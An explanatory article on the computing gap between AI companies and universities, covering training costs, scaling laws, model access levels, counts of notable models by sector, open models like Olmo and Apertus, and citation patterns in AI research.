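# The computing gap between universities and AI companies, and academics' standing to judge frontier models

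## What is the compute divide?

The compute divide is the difference between the computing power that companies and universities can put into research on artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the computing power used to train or run an AI model. A few companies build the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. University groups have far fewer. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues expected academics to play a smaller part in developing, evaluating and criticising such models. Their smaller part in development follows almost directly from the cost of building the models. The prediction about criticism is harder to assess, because people often judge well what they could not have made, and because outsiders lack more than computing power.

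### How training works and what it costs

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. At each training step, a computer runs the model on new text and measures the error, called the loss, which is larger the less probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), leading models were being trained on tens of trillions of tokens, in runs of more than 100 days, before the companies stopped publishing such figures. After this broad training, developers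 usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more selective dataset. A large, broadly trained model that can serve many different tasks is called a foundation model.

Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for computer graphics, became the standard equipment of AI research because they can do many of these operations at once. Researchers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. They measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second.

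A simple rule gives the total for a language model. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting operations. Running the model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so 4 more. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

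GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI trained it in eight sizes, all on 300 billion tokens (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The smallest had 125 million parameters, so its training took 6 × 125 million × 300 billion, or 2.25 × 10²⁰, FLOP. A machine sustaining a million billion operations a second would finish in about two and a half days. The largest had 175 billion parameters, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists its training at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same machine ten years.

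The rule covers a single training run. It excludes earlier trial runs, later fine-tuning, and all the computing needed to run the model for users.

### Why larger runs gave better models

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell smoothly as compute grew, following a power law. If researchers split the extra compute well between model size and data, the loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 per cent. The relation held over many orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a large run would achieve before paying for it. GPT-3 was partly a test of this. OpenAI's team extended the curve by another two orders of magnitude, saw at most a slight departure from it, and found that the lower loss went together with better results on a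 wide range of language tasks.

Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase in compute into more parameters, which turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 further models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Its team tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute budget that had produced the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla was trained on four times as much data and was clearly the better model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, puts the resulting rule of thumb at about 20 tokens per parameter, but warns that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss out of a fixed training budget. Substituting the ratio into the formula gives training compute of 120 times the square of the number of parameters, so a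 model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

Loss is a technical measure, so linking it to ability takes separate evidence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It estimates how much of a model's score came from compute, how much from methods shared across the field, and how much from the private techniques of particular companies. For the best-scoring models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent. Across the whole sample, it accounted for only about a third of the variation. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell fifty-fold over the period, and models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40.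 These are statistical estimates that rest mainly on one test, though a mathematics test gave similar results. They suggest that clever methods can do a lot for small models, but that a developer has little chance of reaching the frontier without a large amount of compute.

Small experiments can also understate an idea's value. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run: the switch to the Transformer, a new network design, and the rebalancing of parameters and data after Chinchilla. If that is right, an idea that looks unremarkable on a university's machine can matter a great deal at a company's scale, and the university has no cheap way of finding out.

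The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from further training after the initial run and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both also take compute, so universities are still constrained, but the size of the initial run is now a less complete measure of that constraint.

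### From university laboratories to company clusters

The basic methods came largely from universities. Backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each parameter, became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, of the University of California, San Diego, and Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that a generation of researchers used to test image-recognition systems, came from Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton and Stanford. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, by then all at the University of Toronto, presented the network now known as AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained its 60 million parameters on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures, using two consumer graphics cards, and it beat earlier systems by a wide margin.

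The Transformer, which underlies nearly all current language models, came from Google. Earlier language networks processed a text one position after another, which left much of a GPU's capacity for parallel work idle. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a design that let a chip process all the positions of a training text at once. Only one of its eight authors gave a university address, and that author had done the work while at Google. Training took eight GPUs three and a half days, for a total of 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives the 2016 release price of that kind of chip as $5,700, so the eight cost around $46,000, which a university could have afforded. In this case, at least, the researchers had moved to a company before the hardware became too expensive for universities.

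Three years later GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as much compute, on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

*Compute Trends Across Three eras of Machine Learning* (Jsevillamol, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) estimates the training compute of 118 milestone systems going back to 1950. Training compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, in line with the general improvement of computer chips, and every five to six months after that. The paper also identifies a separate group of very large runs that began in 2015 or 2016, paid for by big corporations and 100 to 1,000 times the size of the ordinary ones. One reader objected that this group looked hand-picked, but Jsevillamol and colleagues tried other cut-offs and got similar results.

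Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3, so the imaginary machine that needed ten years to train GPT-3 would need about 16,000 years to train Grok 4.

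Cheaper chips offset only part of this. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, but the cost of a frontier training run still grows 3.5-fold annually. If both trends continue, the largest run that a research group on a fixed budget can afford will shrink relative to the frontier by a factor of more than three every year. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else apart from serving its users. In the third quarter of 2026, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

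The cost of compute has limited even OpenAI. While preparing GPT-3, its researchers tried to remove passages from the training text that overlapped with the tests they planned to use, but a bug left some in. By the time they found out, retraining the model would have cost too much, so they published the results with an estimate of how the overlap affected the scores.

A university that rents chips still needs people who can run them. A large model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so engineers have to divide it among many and keep them all exchanging results. Chips fail in the middle of a run, and somebody has to restart the work by hand. Besiroglu and colleagues describe running such clusters as a discipline of its own that needs dedicated staff, whereas doctoral research in machine learning is often done by one person or a small team. They also point out that several of the leading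 company laboratories belong to or have partnerships with firms that sell cloud computing, and so get their machines free or at a discount.

### Degrees of access to a model

Most researchers who study a large model have not trained it, and what they can learn depends on what its owner lets them do. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaced the usual contrast of "open" and "closed" with six levels of access. The examples here come from a slightly finer scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

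| Degree of access | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None (unreleased model) | Nothing, unless the developer makes an exception | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through the developer's own app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send inputs from a program to the owner's servers and collect the outputs | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Also train the model further on chosen examples, without seeing its parameters | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
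| Open weights | Download the parameters, then run, inspect and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Full training record | Also examine the training data and code, and in principle repeat the training | BLOOM (BigScience) |

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another. Most models with open weights come without the data and code that produced them, though people often call these models "open source". They also trail the best closed models, by less than a year at the start of 2026.

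Professional testers usually classify access to a model as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, a tester sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the tester also sees the parameters and the internal activity they produce, and can retrain the model. Grey-box access lies in between and might include the probabilities that the model gave to each token. Open weights give everyone white-box access. A company can also let selected outsiders use some grey-box or white-box methods through a controlled interface without giving them the parameters. This is called structured access, and it is still unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations.

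### Compute, access and information

A researcher outside the companies may lack compute, access to models, or information about them, and fixing one shortage does little to fix the others. A university given ten thousand GPUs could train a bigger model of its own, but it would still see only GPT-5's outputs. Its researchers could examine every parameter of DeepSeek R1, given machines large enough to hold the model, but they still would not know which texts it was trained on. If the model did well on a test, they would have trouble telling whether it had worked out the answers or had been trained on the questions. OpenAI's researchers could investigate that problem with GPT-3 because they had the training text.

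Outsiders can often estimate how much compute went into training a model they cannot access. If they know its parameter count and number of training tokens, they can use the rule of six. Several leading companies no longer publish either number, so for their models Epoch AI estimates compute from the hardware and how long it ran or, failing that, from the model's test scores.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates access to a model from information about it, in this case for specialists whom companies invite to test models for dangerous abilities. It adds a third factor, the time allowed for the work, which was less than a week for one model in 2025.

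The access and computing power a critic needs depend on the claim. To show that a model will explain how to break into a computer network, a tester with black-box access needs one clear success. Showing that the model lacks that ability is much harder, because a failure may reflect a safety filter or a badly chosen question. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access and fuller information reduce the risk of missing an ability the model has. The cleanest way to test why one model is better than its predecessor is to train two models that differ in a single ingredient and compare them. At frontier scale, only the owner of a very large cluster can do that. More GPUs would bring a university closer to running this experiment, but they would not help it find out what a closed model's safety filter is blocking.

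## How many frontier models does industry build?

Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, or 92 per cent, according to Stanford HAI. University teams working alone built one. Epoch AI labels a model "notable" if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, was widely used, cost a great deal to train or mattered historically. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives similar figures for 2024. Both columns below show the count as Stanford HAI first published it.

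| Who built the model | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 55 | 87 |
| Companies and universities together | 5 | 5 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 |
| Others | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 61 | 95 |
| Companies' share | 90% | 92% |

Three companies built 44 per cent of the 2025 models. OpenAI built 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

University researchers helped build more of these models than the table suggests. Stanford HAI credits Tsinghua University with four models in 2025 and the University of Illinois with three, though only six models that year came wholly or jointly from universities. Some of those credits may overlap, because several institutions can share a model. The rule for classifying models may also explain part of the difference. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, a model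 counts as joint work only if at least 30 per cent of its authors come from each side. A model by ten company engineers and two professors would presumably be counted as the company's.

Notable models are also a broader group than frontier models. The notable list includes Google's AlphaGeometry, a specialised system for geometry problems. Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" only if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Companies dominate that smaller group even more, and their dominance took only about a decade to develop.

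### How companies took the lead

Until 2014, universities released more notable models than companies did. Companies' share of the ten largest models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, based on a three-year rolling average in the dataset that Jsevillamol and colleagues assembled. "Largest" here means having the most parameters, which is only a rough substitute for compute, as Chinchilla and Gopher showed, but that can't explain such a large rise. Among ImageNet recognition models published in 2021, those from companies had on average 29 times as many parameters as those from universities.

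A large model is not necessarily a good one. Research groups compare their systems' performance on standard tests called benchmarks. Across 20 benchmarks, covering tasks from image recognition and translation to robotics and common-sense reasoning, companies held the best score 62 per cent of the time before 2017, either alone or together with universities. From 2020 they held it 91 per cent of the time. On one benchmark, which tests how well a system judges the emotional tone of a text, universities led without a company 77 per cent of the time until 2017 and never from 2020. Because these figures count joint teams as industry, they do not show how often companies led by themselves.

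Besiroglu and colleagues selected, from about 650 notable models, those in the top quarter by training compute for their period. University teams built around 65 per cent of these models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams made up only of company researchers built about 81 per cent in 2022. The early figure is probably based on few models, since Epoch AI now lists only about 30 notable models a year for 2014 and 2015, and a quarter of that is seven or eight. But the fall would still be steep if the early share were 50 per cent.

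Joint teams from universities and companies have built about a fifth of the compute-heavy models since 2012, up from less than a tenth in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that some of these collaborations helped academics move into company jobs, and so contributed to industry's later dominance.

The imbalance was sharpest among models that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data, as language models do. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. The largest such model that Besiroglu and colleagues found from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which is trained on protein sequences. Its makers used supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory, but still had less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train industry's largest model. Chinese research organisations built a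 notable fraction of the large models from outside industry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored laboratory, gave its researchers money and compute on a scale that Besiroglu and colleagues call unrivalled.

These findings are less independent than they appear, because Stanford HAI's yearly counts, the share of the ten largest models and the results of Besiroglu and colleagues all draw on the same database, which Epoch AI expanded from one started by Jsevillamol and colleagues. If Epoch AI's staff tend to overlook university models, all three contain the same error. The benchmark results are less vulnerable to this error because they rank models by test score, although someone still has to choose the tests.

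### How Epoch AI decides what is notable

To enter the database at all, a model must learn from data, must actually have gone through training, and must have reliable documentation. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff then mark it as notable if it has any one of the following:

- more than 5,000 citations
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 prices, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
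- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, normally on a recognised benchmark
- an equivalent level of historical significance
- equivalent notability in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

Several of these criteria favour companies. A company can reach a million users within days by adding a model to a popular product, and a university has no such product. The cost test favours companies even more directly, because a model that is expensive enough counts as notable whatever it achieves. To that extent, "companies build most notable models" is true by definition. Once the most expensive model has cost more than $100 million, the 1 per cent rule sets the threshold, which then rises with the cost of frontier models. A university whose spending stays level can therefore meet the threshold one year and miss it a few years later.

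Citations ought to suit universities better, but they take years to build up, and Epoch AI has raised its threshold to 5,000. Its 2024 *Epoch Database Guide* set the threshold at 1,000 and had no cost test. The main database page still gives 1,000 in one place, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* has no entry for the change, so it is unclear when the stricter rule took effect. The higher threshold probably hurts universities more than companies, since a university model with few users and a small budget has few other ways on to the list.

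Lists of notable models also leave out some work that a researcher with a few GPUs can still do. Epoch AI gives the example of *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, which used small models to study how performance grows with compute. It is not notable under the rules because its models were cheap to train, it was not highly cited and it did not attempt a record score.

The count also depends on how staff find models. They watch the news, benchmarks and the main AI companies' announcements, and aim to add the most prominent releases within days, though less prominent ones can take months. Selecting models from recent years also relies heavily on judgement. Our World in Data's *Annual number of AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2025) quotes the dataset's creators as saying that, because the criteria are harder to assess for models from 2020 onwards, "we fall back to a subjective selection".

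Besiroglu and colleagues tried to remove part of this problem. Their source data could include a model because it was widely used or deployed in a notable setting, and they saw that companies, which have customers, would meet these criteria far more easily. Many of the models that qualified only in this way came from industry, including the image generator Stable Diffusion and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The team dropped both criteria and kept models that had set a record, had historical importance, or were among the most cited tenth of machine-learning publications from the same five-year period. Comparing citations within a period is also fairer to recent papers, which have had less time to collect them.

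Universities' share still fell from about 65 to about 10 per cent after these corrections, so the criteria may well exaggerate companies' lead in a given year, but they did not create the trend. Where larger models score better, selecting models by record performance also favours whoever can afford larger ones, and no citation rule can remove that bias. It is arguably a real feature of the field and not a flaw in the measurement.

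### Why past years' totals change

Epoch AI keeps adding models from earlier years and sometimes removes them from its notable list. Stanford HAI's charts of how developers released their models show the effect of these changes over eleven months.

| Year of release | Notable models, as of March 2025 | Notable models, as of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 |
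| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

The total for 2024 grew by 37 models, or more than half. This casts doubt on the 2026 edition's finding that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024. Stanford HAI took its 2025 figure only six weeks after the year ended, while Epoch AI had been adding to the 2024 list for more than a year. At a similar stage, 2024 had 61 models, so the 2025 figure of 95 looks like a rise. A stricter citation rule would explain the fall in the 2018 total, since it would remove older papers with between 1,000 and 5,000 citations, but Epoch AI has not published a reason for the change.

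Late additions probably change the shares as well as the totals. Stanford HAI reported that no notable model of 2024 had come from a university, but cautioned that this meant only that Epoch AI had not identified one, and that academic work can take years to win recognition. The same report put industry's share at 60 per cent for 2023 and nearly 90 per cent for 2024. Universities probably did not fall that far behind in a year. Delays in recognising academic work, or changes in the rules, may account for some of the jump.

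Even if all 37 of the models added to the 2024 list had come from universities, and none of the original company models had dropped off, companies would still have built 55 of 98, or 56 per cent. The real figure is almost certainly much higher, because the additions include company models too.

People tend to keep citing first counts after the data has been updated. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026), a November 2026 article for a group that represents American computing researchers, still gave the 2024 figures as nearly 90 per cent from industry and none from academia. By then, Epoch AI had been adding models to its 2024 list for many months.

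There is no settled count for 2026. Our World in Data, which last updated its copy of the database on 26 November 2026, marks the year as incomplete. That copy held more than 3,700 models of all kinds. Given what happened to the 2024 total, a 2026 figure will not be very reliable until well into 2027, and universities' share will take even longer to settle.

### Fully open models from universities and nonprofits

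Some organisations outside industry do train large language models from scratch, and publish far more about them than companies usually do. The best known are Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and Apertus, from the two Swiss federal institutes of technology (ETH Zurich and EPFL) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Both come with a full training record, including the data and code. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open such models are, also lists YuLan-Mini, from a school of Renmin University in Beijing, and BLOOM. European public supercomputing centres supplied the machines for the 22-billion-parameter EuroLLM.

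Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025. In its paper *Olmo 3*, Ai2 promises the whole "model flow", which lets a researcher trace the finished model back to its training data. The largest version has 32 billion parameters. Training it took 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which is a lot of hardware for a university department but very little for a frontier company.

The results were better than the budget would suggest. Olmo 3.1 Think, an update from December 2025, matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which Stanford HAI attributes to careful selection and cleaning of the training data. This fits Mertens and colleagues' findings about better methods and small models. Still, matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks doesn't show that Olmo is as capable in general, and Grok 4 came out five months earlier, when the frontier was moving quickly.

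Apertus, first released in September 2025, is larger. It comes in versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* describes training on more than 1,000 languages. The developers trained the larger version on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6 million GPU-hours. The rule of six gives its training compute:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Apertus took about 20 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, and far more than 10²³ FLOP, Epoch AI's fixed threshold for a "large-scale" model. But Grok 4, which came out two months earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 80 times as much as Apertus. The Grok 4 figure is an estimate, but even for its least certain estimates Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of 30, which is too small to explain the gap. If compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a factor of 80 is a little over two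 and a half years of growth, so Apertus used roughly as much compute as the largest company models at the end of 2022.

Apertus had a little over 1 per cent of the compute of the largest known company model, while ProtT5-XXL, five years before, had less than 1 per cent. The biggest university-led projects use far more compute than they used to, but their position relative to the frontier has stayed roughly the same. Both models were trained on government supercomputers, which few university groups could hope to use for months at a time.

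The developers of Apertus call it competitive with the top open models of its own size. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that kept the model from competing with its rivals. Openness does not explain why Apertus is behind, because the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's combined index of capability. That lag is much smaller than the gap in compute between Apertus and the frontier. Many of the leading open-weight models, such as Llama and DeepSeek's, are company products, so progress in open models is little evidence of what universities can build.

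The Swiss team lacks user conversations as well as compute. *Apertus 2.0*, a report in the Swiss newspaper Blick, points out that large AI companies learn from huge numbers of everyday conversations with their users, while open models have no such supply. Since September 2026, people who use Apertus through Lumo, an assistant from the software company Proton, have been able to donate anonymised chats to the researchers.

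Work on fully open models continued through 2026. Version 1.5 of Apertus, released in July, added support for images, audio and multi-step reasoning. Ai2 presented Olmo Hybrid at a conference in October. In November, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five much smaller models, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters, and included snapshots from partway through training. They are for researchers who want to study how language models learn but have only modest compute. The largest has less than a tenth of the parameters of Olmo 3's biggest version. These models are not meant to approach the frontier, and they may be more useful to a typical university group than a model that is.

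The Swiss team is now training a larger model, Apertus 2.0, on thousands of GPUs in Lugano. Blick quotes Imanol Schlag, one of the project's two leaders, as saying that it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure. It is due for release in the first quarter of 2027, about a year and a half after the first version. If frontier training compute keeps growing at its recent rate, Apertus 2.0 would need around eleven times the compute of the original to avoid falling further behind.

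## Does industry produce most of the top-cited AI research?

Industry does not produce most of the top-cited AI research on its own. According to Stanford HAI, teams made up only of company researchers wrote six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, down from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022. Universities working alone wrote more than company-only teams in each of those years, even as companies came to build over 90 per cent of notable models. But universities working alone did not write most of the top papers either, because a large share had authors from both universities and companies. More than half of the papers on the 2022 list had at least one company author.

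### Who writes the 100 most-cited papers

To compile each year's list, Stanford HAI reviews the 150 most-cited AI papers from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly publications, and narrows them to 100. It also draws on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. The following breakdown for the first three years is from Stanford HAI's 2025 edition.

| Authors' employers | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
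| Universities only | 34 | 27 | 42 |
| Companies only | 17 | 19 | 7 |
| Universities and companies together | 31 | 35 | 25 |
| Other collaborations between sectors | 17 | 17 | 24 |
| Other | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 98 | 100 |

The 2022 column adds up to 98 because two papers had authors whose sector was unknown. "Other collaborations" covers pairings such as a company with a government laboratory, or a university with a nonprofit.

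Universities alone wrote fewer than half of the top-cited papers in each of these three years. In 2022, they wrote 27, while joint teams wrote 35. Stanford HAI concludes that academia consistently produces the most top-cited papers, which is true if universities alone are compared only with companies alone.

Including joint papers, universities contributed to at least 65 of the top papers in 2021, 62 in 2022 and 67 in 2023. Companies contributed to at least 48, 54 and 32. These are minimums because some of the "other collaborations" also include a university or a company. Universities therefore contributed to about two-thirds of the most-cited papers each year, while companies' share fell noticeably in 2023.

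Google can rank among the leading organisations despite industry's low total because some of its papers are joint work with other sectors. Stanford HAI credits a paper to every organisation that appears on it, but the sector table puts each paper in only one row, so joint papers don't count towards the industry-only total. In 2024 Google and Stanford University tied for first place with seven papers each. Only six papers came from companies alone, so at least one of Google's seven must have had co-authors from outside industry. The same was true in 2022, when Google had 20 papers and the industry-only total was 19, and in 2023, when the figures were eight and seven.

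A joint paper may be mainly the company's work or mainly the university's. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, looked at each paper's first and last authors, usually the person who did most of the work and the senior researcher. Joint papers whose first and last authors were both company researchers resembled pure company papers, with many citations and fairly conventional ideas. Those with academics in both positions had fewer citations and more unusual ideas. Stanford HAI's table does not separate the two kinds, so it doesn't show how much of the joint work to credit to each side.

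### Why a company paper is more likely to be highly cited

Some evidence about papers supports the belief that industry dominates influential research, so people who hold it are not simply confusing papers with models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Several studies, using different samples, also found that company papers are more likely than university papers to be highly cited.

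Liang and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of papers from AI conferences between 1995 and 2020. They counted a paper as highly cited if its citations after five years put it in the top tenth of papers from its year. For papers published in 2015, industry-only teams were about 74 per cent more likely than academic-only teams to write a highly cited paper, and joint teams were more likely still. The order was the same in computer vision, language processing, machine learning, data mining and robotics.

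Some of this advantage comes from the makeup of the teams. Company authors may be more senior or already well known, and larger teams tend to collect more citations. Liang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 149,303 papers, adjusting for team size, the authors' experience and past citations, the year and the subfield. These adjustments reduced the gap between industry and academic teams by about 30 per cent, from 0.263 to 0.184 on a logarithmic scale of citations. Joint teams stayed ahead of both, though by less than before.

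*Analyzing the impact of companies on AI research based on publications* (Färber and Tampakis, 2024) found a similar result for about a decade of AI publications from several scholarly databases. Universities wrote the great majority of the papers, but papers with a company author received significantly more citations and more attention online.

Industry-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers published at ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and identified industry funding from the acknowledgements, where researchers thank their funders. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12 per cent of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. The study defined "highly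 cited" using the h5-index, which is the largest number *h* such that *h* of a conference's papers from the past five years have at least *h* citations each.

This evidence shows who funded the research more than who employed the researchers. A professor with a Google grant counts as industry-funded, while a team of Google employees that acknowledges no funder may count as having no funding. The sample also lacks NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, because the database did not cover it. Even so, a threefold difference is hard to explain by these limitations alone.

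*Visibility Is Not Disruption*, by Chow and Poon, two undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong, has the largest of these samples, with 399,881 AI articles and preprints from OpenAlex published between 2010 and 2021. After statistical adjustments, an academic paper had a 9.4 per cent chance of being in the top tenth of its year for citations over five years. A joint paper had a 15.4 per cent chance and a company paper 19.3 per cent. The study was a final-year project that appeared as a short guest post on a library blog, so it deserves less weight than a full paper, but its result on this point agrees with the others.

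None of the studies establishes why company papers do better. Liang and colleagues suggest that companies have more data, computing power and people. Another likely reason is selection. Doctoral students and young academics need publications to build a career, so universities produce many modest papers, whereas a company can choose to publish only work it expects to attract attention. That would raise the average for company papers even if company researchers were no better.

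Liang and colleagues found that industry teams also cite each other's papers more than expected, while academic teams cite both groups more evenly. Gnewuch and Ruas measured a similar preference among industry-funded papers, but at about 2 per cent, it was far too small to explain the difference in highly cited papers.

### Why universities lead all the same

Universities write so many more papers than companies that they can produce more of the top-cited ones, even though each university paper is less likely to be among them. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 English-language AI papers in 2024, two and a half times as many as in 2013. Among papers with known affiliations, academia produced 68.1 per cent, government institutions 12.4 per cent, industry 11.5 per cent and nonprofits 4.6 per cent.

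Take 1,000 papers with that mix, and apply Chow and Poon's chances of reaching the top tenth:

- 681 academic papers × 9.4 per cent ≈ 64 highly cited papers
- 115 industry papers × 19.3 per cent ≈ 22 highly cited papers

A company paper is twice as likely as an academic one to be highly cited, but universities produce nearly three times as many highly cited papers because they publish about six times as many papers overall.

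The example combines two datasets that do not quite match. The shares are for 2024 while the chances are for 2010 to 2021, and Chow and Poon count joint papers as a separate category, but Stanford HAI does not. The shares are also uncertain. A year earlier, Stanford HAI reported that academia produced 84.9 per cent of papers in 2023 and industry 7.1 per cent. Academia's share had barely moved over the previous ten years, so a real fall of 17 percentage points in one year is hard to believe. The proportion of papers whose country was unknown also nearly doubled at the same time, which Stanford HAI attributes to changes in the catalogue's records. With the 2023 shares, universities would have about 80 highly cited papers in the example and companies about 14.

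The result depends more on location than on the choice of year. In the United States, industry wrote around 24 per cent of AI papers in 2024 and universities 51 per cent. If the same chances of being highly cited apply there, 1,000 American papers would include about 48 highly cited ones from universities and 47 from companies. An American researcher's impression that companies write as much of the important work as universities do may therefore be roughly right about the United States.

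Gnewuch and Ruas's figures allow a similar calculation within one dataset. Industry funded 10 per cent of the papers from 2018 to 2022, public or nonprofit bodies funded 51 per cent, and 39 per cent had no recorded funding. Out of every 1,000 papers, about 12 were highly cited and had industry funding, 20 were highly cited and had other funding, and 8 were highly cited and had no recorded funding. Industry therefore funded roughly 30 per cent of the highly cited papers, three times its share of all papers but well short of half.

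The top tenth is a much lower bar than the top 100 of a quarter of a million papers, so companies' advantage could be larger or smaller in the top 100. Stanford HAI's numbers allow a rough comparison. In 2023, companies alone wrote about 7 per cent of all AI papers and seven of the top 100, while universities wrote 85 per cent and 42 of the top 100. A company paper was therefore about twice as likely as a university paper to make the list, which is close to Chow and Poon's ratio for the top tenth. In 2022, companies had 19 papers on the list and universities had 27. If their shares of all papers were much the same that year, the ratio was about eight to one. Companies' advantage in the top 100 seems to have been unusually large only until 2022.

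### Whose work is more original?

A paper can attract citations by doing a familiar thing well, so researchers have tried to measure originality separately. Liang and colleagues looked at which earlier works each paper cited and how often other papers cited those works together. They classed a paper as atypical if its sources were rarely cited together. In 2020 the median academic paper scored 2.8 times as high on atypicality as the median industry paper, and academic teams still scored higher after adjustments for team size, seniority and subfield.

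This measure captures unusual combinations. One of the highly atypical papers applied a neural network with Bayesian statistics, a way of handling uncertainty, to chest X-rays. A highly cited paper in the same data introduced Adam, which became one of the most common methods for adjusting a network's parameters during training. Adam may well be the more original idea. Work that connects AI with medicine or another distant field will score well almost automatically, and universities are better placed to do such work because they have many departments.

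Earlier research found that novel papers across science tend to receive more citations. In AI, Liang and colleagues found that academic papers were more novel but less cited, and that the citation disadvantage did not fade over time. They suggest that the field may move so quickly that a paper nobody notices at once is out of date before it can gain recognition.

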